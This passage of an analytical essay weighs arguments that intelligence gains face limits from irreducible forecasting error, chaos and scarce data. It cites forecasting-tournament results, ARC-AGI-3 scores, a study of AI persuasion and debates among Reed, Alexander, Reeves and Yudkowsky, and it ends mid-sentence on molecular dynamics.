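No forecaster can reduce the term p(1 − p), while (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's own error. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of falling this year. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The perfect forecaster's score is less than 5% better, and even a superintelligence could not get an expected score below 0.21.

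But p depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who has read the coalition partners' private messages, the chance might be 95%, making the irreducible term only 0.0475. A machine can therefore do better by finding more information as well as by reasoning better. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives examples from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with. Its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. He estimates that an AI model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

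Clifford Sosin, an investor whose 2026 essay Smith quotes, applies a similar argument to knowledge in general. He says people have "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and use reasoning to fill the space between them. He thinks a better reasoner is close to godlike in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, where that space is smooth and answers are easy to check. But he argues that most of what matters depends on complex systems where the space is less smooth and answers are harder to check, and there a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts".

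That is true, but a reasoner can tell people where to look for new facts. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used existing observations of irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the spot and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the prediction. Without Le Verrier's calculation, the search could have taken years.

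### Chaos

Smith adds that even unlimited data might not be enough, because some systems are chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. An initial error e₀ becomes e₀ × e^(Lt) after time t, where L is the rate of growth. Setting this equal to the largest error one can tolerate, and solving for t, gives

forecast horizon = (1/L) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

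Because the forecast range grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, each extra day requires multiplying the accuracy by a fixed factor. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, so that L = ln 2 / 1.5 = 0.46 per day. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately then extends the forecast by ln 10 / 0.46 = 5 days, a hundred times more accurately by 10 days, and a thousand times by 15. A more intelligent forecaster might build a better model or better instruments, but could not change L, which is a property of the weather.

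In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues got almost the same answer from detailed simulations. Useful day-to-day forecasts for the middle latitudes then reached about ten days ahead, and cutting the initial error tenfold would extend that range by up to five days. They expected much less improvement for thunderstorms, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. For the same reason, even near-perfect measurements might not extend forecasts indefinitely. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist famous for the "butterfly effect", concluded that precise, very long-range forecasting "would seem to be nonexistent", as Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* notes.

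AI has improved weather forecasts without clearly passing this limit. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the leading European system on 97% of the measures in the company's comparison, at ranges of up to 15 days, so the older models had not reached the limit. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim produced forecasts that still had some skill after 30 days with GraphCast, another DeepMind model, but they did so by adjusting its starting conditions to fit the weather that followed, which nobody could do in advance. AI models may also be poor guides to where the limit is. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that one model, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, which made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

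Chaos limits action less than it limits prediction. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a given day next spring, but a builder can still put up a roof. Chaos would hinder a machine whose plan depended on one distant event much more than one that could watch what happened and adjust its plan.

### Cloud laws

Smith thinks there may be many regularities between simple laws and chaos that machines can find but people can't. He calls these "cloud laws", meaning patterns that are real and useful but too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human communication and made little progress, but AI models learned to write like people without anyone having found those principles. Smith suggests that economies, politics, plasmas and turbulent air might also follow cloud laws. If they do, he argues,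 Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computers can match AI at science, because each person has to simplify a pattern before passing it on, while a machine can use the whole pattern.

Language is a slightly awkward example, because human brains could already handle it. AlphaFold is a better one, since no biologist can look at a long chain of amino acids and see the shape it will fold into. In both cases, though, developers had plenty of good training data, whereas an economy has only one history, which nobody can rerun with a different interest rate.

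One reader of Noahpinion objected that engineers already control systems without knowing their laws. Most machines use simple controllers that measure how far something has drifted and push it back. AI has helped in a few cases, such as fusion reactors, but the reader thought the benefits there "seem marginal". Smith's idea is plausible, and a few good cases support it, but nobody yet knows how much of the world it applies to.

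### Forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor used their argument to predict that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists this among the "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified" predictions. Results up to December 2026 have not falsified it, because AI has matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them.

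ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions come from regular series such as share prices, and its market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. Its p-value in the overall comparison was 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, 41% of the time.

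The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would compare with the AI systems of 2026. It admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 group worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams regularly do better than individuals.

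Good Judgment also suspects that AI forecasts copy market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, finds that 442 did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. This makes parity on market questions less impressive, because a system could achieve it by repeating a price that human traders set.

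The forecasting website Metaculus runs a better test, FutureEval, in which the humans are live and can talk to each other. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Ten professional forecasters have three days for each question and can discuss it in the comments. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. It then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. When an event happens, the bots score

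100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the bots had finished 0.26 points per question behind, with a p-value of 0.935. The last column of the table converts the average scores into the bots' typical shortfall in the probability they gave to what actually happened.

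| Season | Bots' score per question | 95% confidence interval | Bots' shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from p) | 0.3% |

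In the summer of 2026, when the professional forecasters gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, the bots had typically given it about 49.9%. But the uncertainty is large enough that either side could really have been several points ahead. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, with all 274 together scoring −12.08.

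A bot's rank also depends on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot, running Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. The bot also came 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Two ways to read a tie

A tie between AI and people is consistent with both views of the ceiling. AI should stop at the human level if people are already close to the irreducible error, and otherwise should match them briefly before surpassing them. The bots gained almost 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. That could be the start of a plateau, but the last change was far too small to distinguish from luck.

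Scott Alexander treats forecasting as a test of the whole argument in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting. If AI forecasting levels off at the best human level, he thinks they may also be right about skills such as persuasion and research, but if it goes far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

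Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only about 3% more accurate than very simple statistical models on American football and 6% more accurate on film revenues. In his post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he concludes that most events people care about are nearly as chaotic as next month's weather.

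Alexander replies in a second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), that sport is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain. The best forecasters in Reeves's sports data beat blind guessing by 0.04 Brier points, while the professionals on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at about 70%.

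Alexander also estimates how well the best possible forecaster could do, using three rough analogies with past advances, including the progress of chess programs. If a prediction market gave an event a 50% chance, and the event was going to happen, the best possible AI would forecast 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. These are guesses, but they suggest how large a lead to look for. Forecasting 54% instead of 50% would gain 100 × ln(54/50) = 7.7 points on the Metaculus scale. The summer's result implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so if AI led by that much on most questions, two or three seasons would probably be enough to detect it.

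A lead of that size over professional teams with simple tools would refute Narayanan and Kapoor on a task they chose themselves. The tools would have to stay simple because Narayanan and Kapoor also write that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. If the human team could consult the strongest forecasting bot, no result could count against them.

A lasting tie would prove less than Alexander suggests. Reeves thinks AI will eventually become wildly superhuman at most things, with forecasting the exception. He compares the test to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. The best AI can't win at it more often than a toddler, but nobody would conclude from this that AI is weak. He concedes that a superintelligence might do better at forecasting than he expects.

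AI forecasting systems would still be useful even if they only ever matched human superforecasters. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. By his account, human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

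### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in many tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing to lose. Some researchers only ask whether people believe a claim, and others ask them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a somewhat tougher test in 2025. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz while either a human with a cash incentive or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right or a wrong answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, and people earned less when it argued for wrong answers. This counts against the prediction, but not decisively, because the human persuaders were not trained professionals and the people who earned less had believed something false rather than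 been talked into doing something they knew would hurt them. Reeves, who accepts persuasion as a meaningful test, was still not convinced in July 2026 that AI had become superhuman at it.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this kind, because whether a statement is true or a proof is correct doesn't depend on unpredictable events. If people had been close to a general ceiling on intelligence, AI should have levelled off near the best mathematicians, as it may be doing near the best forecasters.

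In July 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small region around any point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. The AI found a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

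Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 87 years, so they did not miss the answer for lack of time or laboratories. They could have checked the counterexample in an afternoon if anyone had thought of it. Smith reports that AI also solved an important open question in quantum cryptography at about the same time, and that the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best models. Together with the work on the Riemann hypothesis later in the year, these results are hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the human level, at least in mathematics.

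This would not surprise Sosin, who expects AI to excel in smooth fields such as mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could add mathematics to their short list of exceptions, alongside chess. The disagreement is then about how much useful work resembles mathematics and how much resembles predicting elections.

Much of engineering is probably closer to mathematics than the forecasting results suggest. Forecasters have to answer the questions they are given, even when the events are chaotic, but a chemist looking for a better battery material needs only one that works and can discard any candidate whose behaviour is hard to predict. A better mind could find that material sooner, although someone would still have to make and test it.

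## Learning from little data

The limited-impact argument assumes that the data a learner needs to solve hard problems does not exist. For example, a chemist who discards the unpredictable battery materials still has to test the rest, because nobody has yet recorded how they behave. Hosu argues in *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless* that recorded cases can train a system to detect cancer but not to cure it.

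### Missing counterfactuals

The benefit of giving a patient treatment A instead of treatment B is the difference between how that patient would do under each. The patient gets only one treatment, so the medical record can contain only one of the two outcomes. Statisticians call the missing one a counterfactual. Detecting a tumour doesn't have this problem, because the tumour is there or not whatever the doctor decides.

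Records of other patients can help, but they can also mislead. Suppose a hospital mostly gives treatment A to its sickest patients, with these invented results:

| | Severe cases surviving | Mild cases surviving | All patients surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Treatment B | 80 of 200 (40%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

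Treatment A is better than treatment B for both more and less severely ill patients, yet B looks far better overall because it went mostly to people who were less ill. A learner with data on how ill each patient was can correct for this. If the hospital didn't record severity, a million more records of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random, so that the patients who get A and those who get B are alike on average.

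Nobody, human or machine, ever sees how the same patient would do both with and without a treatment. Medicine has still found many cures, because a trial only has to compare averages. Hosu's argument is stronger for treatments that nobody has tried, since the records hold no averages for those and somebody has to run the trial.

The better the treatment, the smaller the trial can be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 770 patients. If the treatment raises survival to 80%, they need about 72. A chemist who thought of the better drug would therefore need less than a tenth of the patients, even though the same statistics apply to everyone. So Hosu's example shows that curing cancer takes experiments, but not that AGI would need as many as people do.

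### The falling apple

Critics of the premise rely on sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each example or unit of experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, made the boldest claim about it in *That Alien Message* (May 2008).

Most of it is a short story. In a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. They work out that this may be a picture of objects in another universe, and they have ten years before the next picture arrives. A few pictures later they understand much of that universe's physics. In the end they outwit the senders, who think slowly and are not very bright. The people in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the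 senders for us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal argued that Yudkowsky's claim is wrong, or at least misleading. He takes it to mean that after three frames the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity among its most likely hypotheses and also give general relativity a fairly high probability.

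He grants that it would learn a lot from the first frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A few more frames suggest that the apple falls with constant acceleration. Later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

The physicist's main objection is that the video doesn't show masses attracting each other, which is what Newton's law describes. Two falling apples move down side by side, not towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. He calculates that this force would move an apple by the width of one atom in ten seconds, but he seems to have forgotten to divide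 by the apple's mass. The correct figure is about thirteen atoms, which is still far too small for a webcam to detect. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Many other theories would fit the same video. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an invisible object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything on the screen, with its centre millions of times farther away. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder. Astronomers did it by measuring tiny anomalies in Mercury's orbit and starlight that bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it grazes the sun.

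The physicist also asked his readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

He reads Yudkowsky as claiming more than Yudkowsky wrote. Anyone fluent enough in geometry could write down the equations of general relativity without seeing an apple, so having the hypothesis isn't much of an achievement. The physicist is right on the more useful point, that the video gives no reason to believe the hypothesis. This fits Yudkowsky's own story, where scientists still had two leading theories after ten years of thinking about the first picture, and needed new data, the first 128 bits of the second picture, to tell which was right.

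### How much one bit can settle

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a mind can learn from data, but thinks it is far beyond anything people have achieved. Probability theory makes the limit exact. When data arrives, the odds between two theories change by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(data | theory 1) / P(data | theory 2)

P(data | theory 1) is the probability that theory 1 gave to the data in advance. Suppose the data is n bits long and theory 1 predicted every bit with certainty, while theory 2 did no better than tossing coins. Theory 2 then gave the data a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so the odds shift towards theory 1 by a factor of 2ⁿ. No theory can gain more than that over coin-tossing. (A theory that said the data was impossible is finished after a single bit.)

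This limit allows a lot of learning from little data. Twenty bits could be enough to pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits. But if two theories gave the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the data doesn't change the odds between them, however many bits it contains.

The apple shows how easily this happens. Suppose a camera takes a frame every tenth of a second, and each pixel covers one millimetre. Under one law of gravity, the apple accelerates at a constant 9.81 metres per second squared. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so it gets very slightly stronger as the apple falls.

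| Time since release | Constant gravity | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| 0.1 s | 49 pixels | 49 pixels |
| 0.2 s | 196 pixels | 196 pixels |

In the last frame, the predicted positions differ by two billionths of a metre, or 1/500,000 of a pixel. The three frames therefore provide no evidence either way, no matter how intelligent the viewer is. They can't even show that the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration.

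A learner could still prefer one theory because it was simpler. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gives more weight to shorter programs, would probably choose constant gravity here and be wrong about the moon. A learner that knew a lot of other physics might prefer Einstein's theory, but it would be relying on evidence from outside the video.

A pendulum clock on top of Mount Everest would settle the matter easily. Newton's law makes gravity there about 0.28% weaker than at sea level, so the clock would lose roughly two minutes a day, whereas under constant gravity it would keep perfect time. Whether the clock ran slow is a single bit of data, but it would distinguish the two theories better than a million frames of the apple.

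A better mind could save the most by learning from little data. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients is spoiling a product. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A researcher who tests half the ingredients together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, needs only ten. That saving is on the scale imagined in *Think Twice*. But no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. This method also works only when the things being tested can be combined in one test, so it would not work for patients on different drugs.

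Even Yudkowsky's critic says that no real AGI would have as little data as the one with the webcam. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post from the same year, argues that the existing internet is almost certainly enough to train a superhuman system, given better algorithms. In the comments, its author conceded that even a superintelligence may need trial and error to develop some technologies, but expected it to need far fewer trials than people do. This claim is much more plausible than the one about the apple, and researchers can test parts of it on existing AI systems.

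### Slow to train, quick to learn

Language models learn language from far more text than children do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, while developers routinely train models on trillions. One trillion is at least 25,000 times what the child hears. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that even a 13-year-old has encountered only 100 million to a billion words.

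Frank also measured how the learning speeds up. He used reports from parents of 1,841 children, who recorded on several occasions which words their child could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

age^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, each hour of hearing speech counts as much as the last. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ran from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, while at κ = 1 it only doubles them. Frank then trained small language models of an old design, GPT-2, on up to 24 million words that adults had spoken to children. The models' κ stayed around 1. Either the children had learned how to learn words or their brains had matured, and the models showed no similar change.

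The comparison is somewhat unfair. A child can see the dog that the word refers to, and starts with a brain that evolved over millions of years. A frontier model also ends up with far more knowledge than any toddler. *Baby Scale* (2026) suggests that the gap probably comes from a mixture of the models' design, the training methods, and the data itself. Still, training is almost certainly a very inefficient way to learn.

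A trained model can also learn new facts and rules while it works on a task, without any change to its internal settings. The best test of this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose players get no instructions and must experiment to learn what the buttons do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, building on Chollet's idea that intelligence is the efficiency of learning.

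*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which counts actions. On each level, the score is essentially

(actions a first-time human player needed / actions the AI needed)²

so an AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. People don't find the games trivial either. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, one game defeated 10 of the 12 people who tried it.

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described models that completed a level without learning how the game worked, so they couldn't apply what they had done to the next one. The table shows later scores. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The best scores came from set-ups that also preserve its earlier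 reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September figures and also found that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's results table lists the later best scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the later standard scores.

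Each action in these games is like a small experiment, so the saving in actions roughly measures r, the factor by which better thinking shortens the other steps of research. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software around Claude Fable 5 that finished all 25 public games with 57% of the actions in the human baseline. That makes r about 1.75, far below the hundredfold saving in *Think Twice*. The true saving on experiments may be larger, because many of the actions are needed just to carry out a solution the player has already found.

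Games also make AI look better at learning than it is. Their rules are simple and the screen shows exactly what happened, whereas a biologist may spend months unsure whether a strange result is a discovery or contamination. The score doesn't count the time the model spends thinking between actions. The models also start with everything they learned from trillions of words, which would lower their score on Chollet's ratio of skill to prior knowledge.

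The head start hardly matters to the limited-impact argument, though, because that argument depends on how many new experiments an AI system would need, not on how much text its developers used. A system could learn language 25,000 times less efficiently than a child and still learn more from each experiment than a professor. On present evidence, AI systems are very slow to train, but once trained they learn about as quickly as people or somewhat faster, at least in simple worlds.

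### Better algorithms or better data

Much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from better methods, with no new training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the simplest case. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning during the task. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and compress long histories to fit in its memory.

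Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, makes the model write its theory of the game as a computer program that predicts the result of each action. The system then replays everything that has happened so far and reports any event that the program gets wrong. Once the program matches all these events, the model can use it to search for a winning plan without using up any actions. It then carries out the plan in the real game, stopping at the first result the program didn't predict. With Claude Fable 5, Schema raised the score from 58.7% to 99.2%.

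The researchers also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when the model wrote its theory in ordinary prose and 52.4% when it continued with a plan after something unexpected happened. In one game, where the player has to fit pieces together, the prose version kept going back over the same rules and took 1,219 actions to finish a level that the full system finished in 279. Careful scientists work much as Schema does, so AI may have trailed people partly because of the method it used.

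The evidence on training is less clear. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compares four model designs after training on the same text. The smaller versions answered between 28% and 31% of factual questions correctly, and the larger ones between 30% and 34%, so design made only a modest difference. But *Once Upon a Time* reports that changes to the design and the training objective brought the most promising improvements in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Frank notes that ordering a child's input by age or difficulty has not helped models.

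Outside such contests, developers can improve the data, and this seems to account for much of their progress. The writer Tom Reed cites the analysts Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that better data explains most of the gains in intelligence per unit of computing. He takes this as a sign that the industry has a weak record on sample efficiency. But sample efficiency measures learning per example, not per unit of computing. Removing junk from a training set saves computing power without showing whether a new algorithm could have learned as much from less data. The evidence supports a narrower worry, that companies have improved their models largely by finding better data and can't do this where no data exists.

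### Practice that nobody recorded

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems able to do all AI research would still not quickly become superintelligent at everything else. In his view, a data centre full of geniuses, cut off from the economy, would not work out how to cure Alzheimer's or run a very large company. He named the essay after Goodhart's law because he thinks such a system would keep getting better at its own tests without getting better at the tasks they are meant to measure.

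Reed begins from the idea that skill takes practice. AI can outscore law graduates on the bar exam without being able to work as a lawyer, and Reed thinks this is because the systems have had a chance to practise some tasks but not others. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds artificial tasks for training AI. By its account, an engineer spends about a week on each task, which is meant to fix one weakness noticed in a leading model. Reed reasons that developers wouldn't have to fix weaknesses one by one if practice in one area carried over well to others.

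He may be right about how training worked in early 2026, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the general claim. Models went from scoring almost nothing to matching humans on games whose rules they had to discover as they played. Developers may have had them practise on similar games, though not on the games in the test. A reader of the essay argued that the ability to generalise sometimes improves suddenly during training, so slow progress so far doesn't rule out a jump.

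Reed's best argument is that most of the text on the internet describes work without recording how anyone did it. For example, there is no public archive showing step by step how people closed investment deals. Programming and mathematics are exceptions, because the code or the written proof is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed compares training on text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He notes that Claude writes well about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

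This helps explain why AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics. But a description is more useful than Reed acknowledges. Medical students read about an operation before they assist with one, so they need less practice.

He then argues that greater sample efficiency wouldn't help, because even a thousandfold improvement is useless if the amount of relevant data is zero. The arithmetic is correct, and it agrees with the limit on what a bit can settle, but it is doubtful that the amount is zero. Someone closing their first investment deal has no record of earlier deals either, but their knowledge of money, contracts and people is relevant. The better a learner generalises, the more data is relevant to it, and the amount may range from almost nothing to a large part of the internet. Reed's argument therefore depends on his earlier claim that skills don't carry over, so it can't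 also be used to support that claim.

The argument is strongest for facts that depend on particular circumstances. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and no amount of general knowledge would reveal which radio frequencies the Russians began jamming last week. But he says in a footnote that AI could already help people design better drones faster. He doubts that it could do the whole job without advice from the front or without watching its first prototypes crash.

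### Simulated practice

Companies might make up for missing data by letting their systems practise in a simulated world. Reed objects that the systems couldn't tell whether they were improving. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software. If graders do this badly with code, he asks, how would a system tell whether it had become better at winning a presidential election?

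This is a good reason to distrust laboratory scores, but it applies to some tasks more than others. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this weakness, and a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. When a simulation does have errors, a company can correct it by occasionally comparing it with reality. That takes some real experience, but much less than doing all the practice in the real world.

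Reed's more ambitious argument comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. They held that a market creates information about prices and preferences as millions of people decide what to buy and at what price, rather than just revealing information that somebody could have looked up. Before a product goes on sale, no data exists on how well it will sell, so a simulator has nothing to copy. Reed compares this with playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is useless within five minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

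Unknown preferences can still be partly predicted. Shops order stock before they know what customers will buy, and the best AI forecasters now roughly match professional ones on political events. Reed's claim that the outcome doesn't exist yet is true of every prediction, including good ones. He can fairly say that some error will remain, that it will be large for new products and new political situations, and that only acting will remove it. The argument also doesn't apply to most of natural science, which doesn't depend on people's preferences. Missing biological data, for example, comes from laboratories and patients.

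### Learning on the job

People often do well in unfamiliar jobs because they learn as they go. An AI that could do the same wouldn't need a record of the work beforehand. Reed considers this the obvious objection to his essay. He replies that researchers in a sealed data centre couldn't develop such a learner, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. Evolution had such a range when it produced human learning.

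He asks for too much in his reply, because the learner doesn't have to be perfect, and the problems used to develop it don't have to resemble the ones it will meet later. Human brains evolved before there were law firms or microscopes, and people learn to use both. Developers can also invent new problems, such as the 135 hand-built games in ARC-AGI-3. We don't yet know whether a system that learns new games quickly would learn to run a factory as quickly, so Reed's warning about laboratory scores is reasonable on this point.

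Existing systems learn on the job, but in a limited way. The tests with preserved reasoning show that a model can build up an understanding of a game over many levels. Zeng and colleagues found that their model could keep doing this for tens of thousands of actions in a maze, where it reached the median of the top 50 human players. But the model's internal settings don't change, so whatever it learns must be stored in notes, programs or saved reasoning. This works well when a short program can express the lesson, but it would probably work less well for the feel of a negotiation or a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull.

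If Reed is right, AI companies will have to deploy their systems in the economy and persuade customers to share data on what happens. They might also buy businesses, or build factories and pay workers to wear cameras. He thinks owners of useful records, from the Ukrainian army to old European manufacturers, have more bargaining power than they realise. He thinks superintelligence is still possible but will take longer to arrive, and he says the world will almost certainly look abnormal within fifty years.

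How much slower depends partly on how many copies of an AI can share what they learn. A new lawyer learns from one set of clients at a time, but copies of an AI could work for a thousand firms at once and pool their lessons, if the firms allowed it. They would learn fastest in jobs where results come quickly. A system that handles customer complaints could learn from a million of them in a week, while one that designs cancer drugs might wait five years to find out how many patients had survived.

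## Simulation in place of experiment

A computer might be able to calculate data that a learner needs but nobody has recorded. A machine that could simulate a tumour accurately could try a million treatments on it before anyone mixed a drug, and it could return the tumour to its original state after each failure, which no hospital can do. Hosu accepts that this would solve the problem of missing counterfactuals, but his premise is that accurate simulation is far too expensive. That premise has held up less well than his passing remark that the things people can simulate easily are mostly either very simple or things they already have good data on.

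### Counting the steps

Hosu's example comes from molecular dynamics, the standard way to simulate proteins, DNA and other large molecules. As *AMBERff at Scale* explains, the program treats atoms as balls and the bonds between them as springs. A set of formulas called a force field gives the total energy U of any arrangement of the atoms. The program then goes round a loop:

1. Work out the force on every atom, which is the rate at which U falls as that atom moves: F = −dU/dx.
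2. Divide by the atom's mass to get its acceleration: a = F/m.
3. Move every atom forward by a short time step Δt, so that its new position is x + vΔt + ½a(Δt)², and update its velocity v.
4. Start again from the new positions.

Working out the forces takes most of the computing time, according to *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025).

The time step has to be much shorter than the fastest motion in the molecule. Bonds to hydrogen atoms vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so programs usually hold those bonds rigid and use a step of about two femtoseconds. But many of the events biologists care about, such as a protein folding or a drug leaving its target, can take a millisecond or longer. One millisecond requires

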